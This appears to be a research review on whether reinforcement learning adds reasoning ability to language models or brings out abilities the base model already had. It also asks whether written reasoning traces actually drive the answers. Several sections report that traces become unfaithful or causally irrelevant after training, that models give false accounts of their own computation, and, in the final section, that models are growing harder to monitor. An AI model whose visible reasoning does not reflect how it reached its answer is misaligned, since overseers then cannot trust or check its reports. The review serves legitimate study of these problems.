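| Human input | STaR | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None apart from the worked examples | A fixed template that asks for reasoning, then an answer |
| Problems | People, with answers | People, with answers or tests; programs generated some of the puzzles |
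| Example reasoning, besides training text | About ten worked examples | None |
| Scoring rule | An answer key | An answer key or tests, plus a rule about format |
| Control of search and stopping | The model writes one chain and ends it | The model, up to a length limit that people set |
| Update rule | Fine-tuning on the solutions that the program keeps | GRPO, with settings that people chose |

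If "without human-designed prompts" means without a human-written reasoning procedure, R1-Zero comes close. Its template asks the model to reason but doesn't say how, and the Qwen experiments suggest that some models can reason without being asked. A stronger claim is hard to support mainly because the pretraining text contains human reasoning. R1-Zero clearly fails the strictest reading, because people set both the goal and the scoring rules.

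DeepSeek then added more human guidance. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so annotators rewrote a sample of them in a conversational style, and another model rewrote more traces using these as examples. Fine-tuning the base model on the results produced an early version of DeepSeek-R1 that scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. After further training, the final model scored 79.8%. Guo and colleagues also warn that the lively, first-person reasoning DeepSeek-R1 became known for should not be mistaken for human-like intelligence, because its patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

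Worked examples in the prompt, which had tripled GPT-3's score on GSM8K in 2022, consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse. Its developers advise users to describe the problem, specify the answer format, and leave out examples.

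## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability or brings out what was there

Reinforcement learning may have raised R1-Zero's scores by adding new abilities or by bringing out abilities its base model already had. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish between the two, so researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves the same problems as the trained model, training may only have made rare successes more common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind, and much of the later research responds to it.

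### Counting success over many attempts

The test uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly *k* answers and looking for a correct one would give a noisy estimate, so researchers draw a larger number, *n*, count the *c* correct answers, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* answers that contain only wrong answers. Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a problem and 2 are right. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A benchmark's score is the average pass@*k* over all its problems.

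Two models' pass@*k* scores can cross as *k* grows. If a base model solved each of ten problems on 1% of attempts, its pass@1 would be 0.01, but its pass@256 would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92. If training then produced a model that always solved six of the problems and never solved the other four, that model would score 0.60 at every *k*. The trained model would be 60 times as accurate on one attempt, but the base model would overtake it at 92 attempts.

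Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For maths, they compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with versions trained by RLVR. They used six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models led at small *k*, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming problems and for maths problems with images.

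The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting models. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those.

Longer training widened the difference between the two measures. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on competition maths.

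| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but leaves its reasoning "bounded by" the base model. They suggest this is because the model generates its own training attempts. There are so many possible texts that an attempt far from what the base model would write is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's reasoning, doesn't have this limitation. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every *k*.

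Some of the paper's own results are less clear-cut. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms it compared, three left pass@256 on the test problems at 69.2% to 69.7%, level with or slightly above the base model's 69.1%. Narrowing therefore seems to depend partly on the algorithm and on how long training lasts.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These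 samples are small, but the programming results agree with them, and a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of programming tests.

A larger check reached the opposite conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked the reasoning in each solution several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at up to 1,024 attempts, although the base model caught up when only answers were counted. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, perhaps because the training had covered only maths problems with whole-number answers.

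Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. As an invented example, suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and a quarter of attempts are sound. The average reward is then 0.375 and its standard deviation 0.484. In GRPO, a sound attempt has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.375) / 0.484, or +1.08, and a flawed one has −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

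This argument doesn't show that the sound reasoning was new, because it assumes a model that already produces some. The comparison at 1,024 attempts is better evidence of a wider range, but it depends on the judge, which may favour the fuller working that trained models often write. The reward also corrects reasoning slowly. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning.

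### Longer training

ProRL, a paper on prolonged reinforcement learning, offers another reply. It suggests that earlier researchers trained models on a single subject, such as maths, and stopped before the models had explored much. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve a wider range of problems after longer training. However, that model was not a base model, because it had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

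Four of ProRL's developers then helped test it with far more attempts. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave the starting and trained models up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the task, and compared which questions each solved at least once. The second version of ProRL and its starting model solved the same 2,388 of about 3,400 questions. ProRL also solved 48 that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight models they tested, though only slightly in some of the larger ones.

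The totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first-attempt success rate rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL still had a higher success rate at the largest number of attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL's success rate was 28% on the first attempt, compared with 4% for the other model, but after 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40%.

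Wu and colleagues also trained one Qwen model on the same set of problems in two ways, by fine-tuning on written solutions and by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning kept or increased the share of problems solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of problems in one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the fine-tuned model. Within 256 attempts, it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the fine-tuned model and 63.2% for the base model. So the losses don't come from the problems or from training in general.

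Some of ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in thousands of attempts could easily fail to solve it in a repeat. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce more than three times as many losses as gains. The result supports a narrower version of ProRL's claim, in which long training lets a model solve some new problems, mostly outside maths, but leaves it unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

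### Combining skills the model already has

Most hard problems take several steps, and the chances of success at each step multiply together. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that reinforcement learning can therefore create an ability by making familiar steps more reliable. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time without having learned any new steps.

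To test this, Wang and colleagues invented notations for four algebraic systems, including one presented as knitting instructions and another based on a Rubik's Cube, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable, which the researchers defined as success at least one time in eight. The average success rate on the newly solvable problems was about 60%. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single operations they had been good at.

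Whether reinforcement learning seems to have added a new ability depends on how many attempts the original model gets. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, but a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would usually count such a problem as beyond the original model, while Yue and colleagues, who drew up to 1,024 answers, would usually count it as within reach.

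Combining steps can also be a skill in itself. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has, for instance going from *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) to *f*(*g*(*x*)). *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result in tension with theirs, from experiments on chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After reinforcement learning, models that had seen two-part chains during fine-tuning improved substantially on chains of three to five parts, but models that had learned the separate skills without seeing any chains didn't improve at all.

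*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical generalisation, found a similar limit. After reinforcement learning on two separate skills, models often scored more than 69% on each but almost always failed on problems that needed both. The general-purpose models that Wang and colleagues used could probably work through a long expression before training began, which would explain why practice on single operations was enough for them.

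Training on combined problems works better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second requires the answer to the first, then tested models on problems joined in threes. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 73.7% after this training, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning without joined problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training carries over more from combined tasks to individual skills than the other way around.

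Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked more closely at what transfers by drawing each solution to the Countdown number game as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could build tree shapes they had not seen in training and solve games with more numbers. The models mastered trees that split the work evenly earlier than long, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult throughout.

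These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than repeat solutions the base model already gives. It can extend a way of combining skills to longer and differently structured problems. But the model first needs some experience of combining skills, and in most of these experiments people supplied that experience through the examples or the design of the training problems.

### A curriculum with a teacher

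GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails, so the problems just out of a model's reach are the ones it can't use. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, bring some of these problems within reach by having a teacher model solve a few of them. Each of their three rounds has the same steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, which shows which problems it solves easily, rarely or never.
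2. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solves rarely or not at all, and the researchers fine-tune the model on them.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty.

The curriculum raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three maths benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, pass@256 was 73.6% before training, 55.4% after ordinary RLVR and 88.0% after the curriculum.

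The curriculum doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues as directly as the paper's title suggests, because Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's reasoning can widen a model's range. Cai and colleagues did not report a model fine-tuned on the same solutions without reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how much the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning each contributed.

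Some of their starting scores also look too low. They report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.3% for the base version of that model on 120 AIME problems from four years, including 2024. Another of the curriculum's starting models scored 0% on its first attempt at AIME 2024, yet Wen and colleagues relied on the same model to judge mathematical reasoning. The test settings may have suppressed abilities that these models had, and the curriculum may have recovered some of them. The Llama result is less open to this objection, but it needs to be repeated under settings that let the starting model reach its best score.

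### Wrong rewards and familiar test questions

If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the reward may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found that the scores of some Qwen models rose even when the reward was random or favoured wrong answers. Wu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt that higher scores reflect deeper reasoning.

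A random reward contains no information about which attempts are right, so a model can't learn how to solve a problem from it. The gain has to come from some other effect of training, such as making the model use a format or method that already suits it. Such effects can be large, as the experiments with R1-Zero's template showed.

Benchmark contamination is another possible explanation. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the text that a model learned from. The model may then remember an answer without being able to work it out, and training that makes it recall such answers more often will raise the model's score, whatever reward it uses. Wen and colleagues note that Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included problems from MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another maths competition, and that outsiders can't check this without knowing how its developers chose the data.

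Contamination can make reinforcement learning look more effective than it is, but it can also inflate the base model's score at large *k*, since a remembered answer that appears once in 200 attempts counts as a success. AIME 2025 took place after Qwen2.5's training data ended, so it avoids this problem for that model, and Wen and colleagues found an especially clear advantage for the trained model there. The made-up notations that Wang and colleagues used also avoid contamination, and models still improved on them.

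Given the random-reward result, a higher score alone doesn't show that a model learned from its reward, particularly for a Qwen model tested on an old benchmark. Accurate rewards may still teach a model something. Much of the evidence on both sides of the dispute comes from Qwen models, which makes it harder to say whether either conclusion applies to other models.

### Opening words and later decisions

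Pass@k compares finished answers, so it can't show where in a solution the trained model does better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues studied this by changing a base model's solutions as it wrote them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tested how much of this gain they could recover without training the base model.

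The first test used power sampling, which favours whole responses that are already likely under the base model. If reinforcement learning only made those responses more likely, power sampling should recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. It recovered 18% of the gain on the easier MATH-500 problems, but on AIME it did no better overall than always taking the most probable next token. It also left more responses without a final answer, so a higher length limit might have helped.

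The main method runs the base model and the trained model on the same text. Where their most probable next tokens differ, a program inserts the trained model's token, and the base model generates the rest. The program inserted about 4% of the tokens.

| Change to the base model's writing | Accuracy on AIME | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
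| Begins with "Alright", then uses the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Uses the trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Writes "Wait" whenever a fixed rule requires it | 4.5% | None; accuracy fell |
| Trained model writes everything | 19.3% | 100% |

The word "Alright" alone accounts for about a third of the gain. The trained model nearly always opens with it, while the base model often starts calculating immediately. This resembles Wang and Zhou's finding that a different first token can lead a model to write out a worked solution. The effect is smaller here, perhaps because the problems are harder.

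The later tokens contributed more, adding another 5.2 points (56% of the gain) with the same opening, though some of their benefit may depend on that opening. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful solutions to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and fewer than 3% were opening or pausing words such as "Wait". In one solution, the base model had added two numbers to get 809 and was about to move on when the program inserted "Wait". The base model then checked whether it had counted anything twice.

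Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule more than halved the base model's accuracy, because the rule often interrupted reasoning that was going well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. They haven't tested this directly, and they ran the experiments with openings and fixed rules on only one small model.

The results support part of each side's case. The base model wrote 96% of the text and could carry out a good solution once something steered it there, as one would expect if training brings out existing abilities. But its own preferences didn't lead it to the right choices. Although the inserted tokens made up only 4% of the text, an average response of about 6,200 tokens had about 250 of them.

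The combined system also solved more problems over many attempts, with a pass@256 of 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Running two models takes more compute, but the result suggests that a model can become more accurate without narrowing the range of problems it can solve as much as ordinary training does.

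Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that the gain also comes mostly from a small part of the change to the model's parameters. Every ten training steps, they kept only the strongest single direction of change in each of the model's weight matrices (the tables of numbers that make up most of its parameters). Accuracy on new Countdown problems was only slightly lower than with full training. They interpret this as support for the view that training improves how a model samples answers. But a simple change to the parameters could also produce a new ability, so the finding doesn't settle whether training adds reasoning ability.

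### What pass@k can decide

Pass@k can't show that a solution is entirely outside a model's abilities. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. The measure shows only whether success is common enough to appear in a given number of attempts. If a model fails all 256 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

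This makes pass@k better at detecting losses than at ruling out gains. If a trained model keeps failing on problems that its base model solved with sound reasoning, training has made the model less likely to find those solutions. But pass@k at *k* = 1,000 is almost the same for a base model that solves a problem 1% of the time and a trained model that solves it every time, even though this improvement may be the most useful result of training.

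A high pass@k is useful to a user only if they can recognise the right answer among the attempts. A base model that is right 1% of the time gives about two or three correct answers in 256 attempts, and a person without an answer key can't easily find them. A majority vote will usually fail too if the model repeats any wrong answer more often than the right one. Sampling many times is an alternative to training when a program can check each attempt quickly, as with code that has good tests. For most other questions, users can't get the performance that a high pass@k measures.

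When a model learns to reliably find answers it used to find once in hundreds of tries, that should count as improved reasoning. By the same standard, a student who solves one equation in 200 hasn't learned algebra, even if that one solution is sound. Reliability also lets a model solve longer problems, which require many steps to go right in a row.

Bringing out an ability the model already has is still different from discovering a method. The evidence that reinforcement learning alone discovers methods is weak, at least for the open models of up to 32 billion parameters in these experiments. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

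The distinction matters for a model that is supposed to keep improving itself, because reinforcement learning can build only on successes the model produces. If the model stops finding a solution, later training can't strengthen it. Wu and colleagues followed one run and counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 256 attempts. After 30 training steps, the model solved 13 olympiad problems that it hadn't solved before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

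## Whether the written reasoning is imitation

Pass@k and the usual reward in RLVR measure whether a model's answers are right, not whether the model used its written steps to reach them. If the steps only look like reasoning, a model that criticises or trains on them may be improving text that had little to do with the answer.

### Two claims about imitation

*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (Shao and Cheng, 2025) argues that a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" makes a model imitate the form of reasoning. The model's pretraining text contains many step-by-step explanations, and the prompt makes similar text more likely. Each step the model writes then influences the next. The steps often lead to right answers because similar steps came before right answers in the training text. On this view, the model doesn't need to understand why one step follows from another.

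One paper defines "true reasoning" by five abilities: combining known concepts and rules in new ways, working with abstract symbols, understanding causes, staying logically consistent, and applying principles to problems with an unfamiliar structure. The paper contains no experiments, but it predicts that an imitator will do badly on problems unlike those in its training, react to small changes of wording, and make plausible-sounding mistakes. Its example is a model that adds three-digit numbers by copying the procedure for carrying, but fails when the same sums appear in an unfamiliar symbol system.

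*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's reasoning trace doesn't have to lead to the answer in a way a reader could follow. The paper accepts that writing the trace raises accuracy and that some passages may happen to make sense. It suggests treating the trace as an addition to the prompt, which training has tuned to make the right answer more likely and which could work even if people found it unreadable. If so, right answers should often follow invalid traces, and training on meaningless traces should still help. Reinforcement learning that rewards only answers should improve the answers without making the traces more valid.

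Either claim could be true without the other. A model could solve a new problem after writing nonsense, or reproduce a textbook solution in which every step is valid. Imitation and reasoning are also compatible, since a child who learns long division by copying a teacher can go on to divide numbers the teacher never used. Researchers need to find out how far a copied procedure extends to test the first claim, and change the trace to see how that affects the answer to test the second.

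### Mazes with the wrong working

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes because ordinary prose is hard to check mechanically. Four of its five authors also co-wrote the position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues. A model receives a 30 × 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal, and has to write a path from the start to the goal. It first writes a record of a search by A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

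A\* scores each cell by adding the number of moves from the start to an estimate of the remaining distance, which here ignores the walls. A cell three moves from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, scores 3 + (4 + 2) = 9. The algorithm keeps a list of cells it could explore, takes the one with the lowest score, adds that cell's neighbours to the list, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Each line of the trace records one of these operations, so a program can replay the trace and reject it if any line breaks the rules, for instance by entering a wall.

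The team trained small models from scratch, each with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes. Some models saw only the mazes and their correct paths. Others also saw the A\* trace for each maze. A third group saw shuffled traces, so each maze and its correct path came with the trace of a search through a different maze. These traces had the right format but the wrong walls, start and goal.

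| Paths solved | Trained on loop-free mazes, tested on the same type | Trained on loop-free mazes, tested on caves | Trained on random walls, tested on the same type | Trained on random walls, tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No traces | 10.0% | 0.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They described a search through a different maze, but on familiar types of maze they still gave a correct path more than half the time. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes gave a correct path after an invalid trace. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on loop-free mazes came after a valid trace, compared with 81.1% from the model trained on mazes with random walls.

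When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the random-wall model further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, its accuracy on that type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model with correct traces didn't show this decline.

They also question whether a longer trace means more work on a harder problem. A model trained on loop-free mazes wrote longer traces for those that took A\* more operations to solve, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. Given 100 grids with no walls between start and goal, the model solved five and often kept writing until it ran out of space. So trace length can follow difficulty on familiar problems without measuring effort in general.

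The swapped traces show that a trace can raise accuracy without describing the problem. Extra text alone probably doesn't explain this, because a row of dots didn't help LaMDA and meaningless filler didn't help Llama learn Countdown. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%, so they suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. It remains unexplained why an irrelevant search helps so much.

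A test on a pretrained model gives weaker support for Valmeekam and colleagues' main finding. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the searches written out in English. On the hardest loop-free type, it solved 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped ones and 78.2% with none. The content of the traces did matter in this model, since correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze. Swapped traces beat having no trace on only one type, where the model solved 0.7% with swapped traces and 0.2% with none. They call these results consistent with their main finding because every fine-tuned version did better than the original model, but that comparison mostly reflects the value of training on mazes.

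Other pretrained models behaved more like the small ones. Kambhampati and colleagues describe question-answering experiments in which Llama and Qwen models did better after fine-tuning on incorrect intermediate steps than on correct ones. So the effect occurs in some but not all pretrained models, as well as in models trained from scratch.

### Letter puzzles outside the training data

To test Shao and Cheng's prediction about unfamiliar problems, researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) met this requirement in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by using strings of letters and two operations. A *rotation* moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. A *shift* moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace gives the string after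 the first operation.

Models trained from scratch solved every problem that used a familiar combination of steps. When they had practised every combination except two rotations, they solved 0.01% of problems that required two rotations. Two rotations should turn ABCD into NOPQ and back into ABCD. The models got the first step right every time, but then followed the familiar pattern of rotating and then shifting, which gives OPQN.

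The opposite also happened. A model trained on the two operations in only one order wrote the steps in that order even when the problem reversed them. It still got every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result. For example, ABCD becomes OPQN whether it is rotated or shifted first. Checking only the final answers would have missed the mistake in the written steps.

Zhao and colleagues explain such failures by the distance between training and test problems, and offer a theorem in support. It says that the expected error on test problems is at most

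training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

where *B* is the largest possible error on one problem and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two sets of problems differ. This is only an upper limit. Once Δ reaches one half, the limit is at least *B*, so the theorem allows total failure but doesn't predict it. The case for their explanation rests on the experiments.

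Zhao and colleagues partly address the objection that results from very small models trained only on letter strings may not apply to large ones. Their models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones failed in the same way. The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the puzzles. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%.

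The breadth of the training data may matter more than model size, however. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both pretrained models scored 0% on single-step problems, which should be easier. The narrow fine-tuning may have taught them a rigid two-step template that hid abilities they had before. The small models also learned the missing combination quickly when it was added as about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. In Wang and colleagues' algebra experiments, practice on single operations was enough for models to solve some combined problems. Zhao and colleagues show that a learned procedure can be brittle when the training examples are all alike, but they don't show that a model with varied training has the same limits.

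### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A more direct test is to cut a trace short and see whether the model would give the same answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this before and after reinforcement learning. Suppose a trace has *T* tokens, and let *p*ₖ be the probability the model gives its final answer after only the first *k* of them. They define the trace's causal importance as

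CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) measures how much two probabilities differ. It is 0 if they are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1. For example, a model might end up 90% sure of its answer. If it was already 90% sure before writing anything and remained so throughout, the causal importance is 0. If it was 10% sure for the first half of the trace and 90% sure for the rest, each position in the first half contributes 0.53, and the average over the whole trace is 0.27.

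Because the score is averaged over positions, a low score can mean that most of a trace was unnecessary rather than all of it. If the same jump comes a tenth of the way through and the rest of the trace only confirms the answer, the score is only 0.05, even though the model needed the first tenth. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models often write long confirmations like this.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can work from the trace without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times. A trace that says only "apply the operations in order" fails, because the reader needs the question to know what the operations are. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with some steps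 missing.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including matrix manipulation, number puzzles and geometry, with a prompt like R1-Zero's. The causal importance of the written reasoning fell on 19 tasks and its sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which suggests that the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to write. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a logic puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its prompt.

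On many of these tasks the model didn't need a trace. When Yu and colleagues trained it again to answer immediately, it learned about as well on tasks where causal importance and sufficiency had both ended up low. Where at least one had ended up high, training with a trace gave an accuracy 18 points higher. On the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. So rewarding right answers can lead a model to rely on its written reasoning when the task requires it, but doesn't encourage this otherwise.

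People can supply that reason. On eight tasks where both measures had collapsed, fine-tuning on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised causal importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, with similar accuracy and without the traces. In both cases, people rather than the model decided that the written reasoning should matter.

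A trace can affect the answer without working as an explanation. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the trace as storage for the partial results that the model has to pass from one token to the next. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that stripping traces down to numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. In Beth's problem, that would remove the sentences around the 8, the 96 and the 6. The storage view fits the hard MATH result better than the idea that traces have no effect on the answer, and it explains why a fluent sentence in a trace may contribute nothing.

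### Whether models can report their own states

To reason about its own reasoning, a model needs some access to its own processing, as well as the ability to write a useful trace. Without that access, it could still imitate people by repeating what they say about their own thinking. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for such access at Anthropic by changing a model's activations and asking the model what it noticed.

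To find a pattern that represents a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Lindsey counted a report only if, before naming the concept, the model said that it had noticed something. Otherwise the model could have written the word because of the injection and then inferred from its own text that a thought had been injected.

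Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought. Injecting concepts also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions that it would normally answer no. None of the base models tested detected injected concepts more often than they gave false alarms, so this ability seems to depend on later training.

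Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, the dependence must not come from the model reading text it has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own before reporting it. The experiment tests the first three but gives only indirect evidence for the fourth. The model's reports also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

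In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. The models seem to detect something odd and then guess what it is.

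Even the detection is partly in doubt. At one of the settings that worked best, Qwen also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is genuine.

These results count against the strongest form of the imitation view, that everything a model writes about itself echoes human text. Opus 4.1 could not have learned from human text which trials contained an injection. But noticing an injected concept is much simpler than knowing how it solved an equation, and Lindsey points out that models can give false accounts of how they do calculations. A model that used such accounts to plan its own learning would often be guessing.

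### Hard problems without written steps

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Shao and Cheng's account doesn't easily explain this. They argue that models succeed because the written steps keep them close to text that usually ends in a right answer, but a model that writes no steps lacks that guidance. It could still be drawing on memorised solutions, so the finding doesn't establish that it reasons in Shao and Cheng's sense, but it does mean that imitating the form of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

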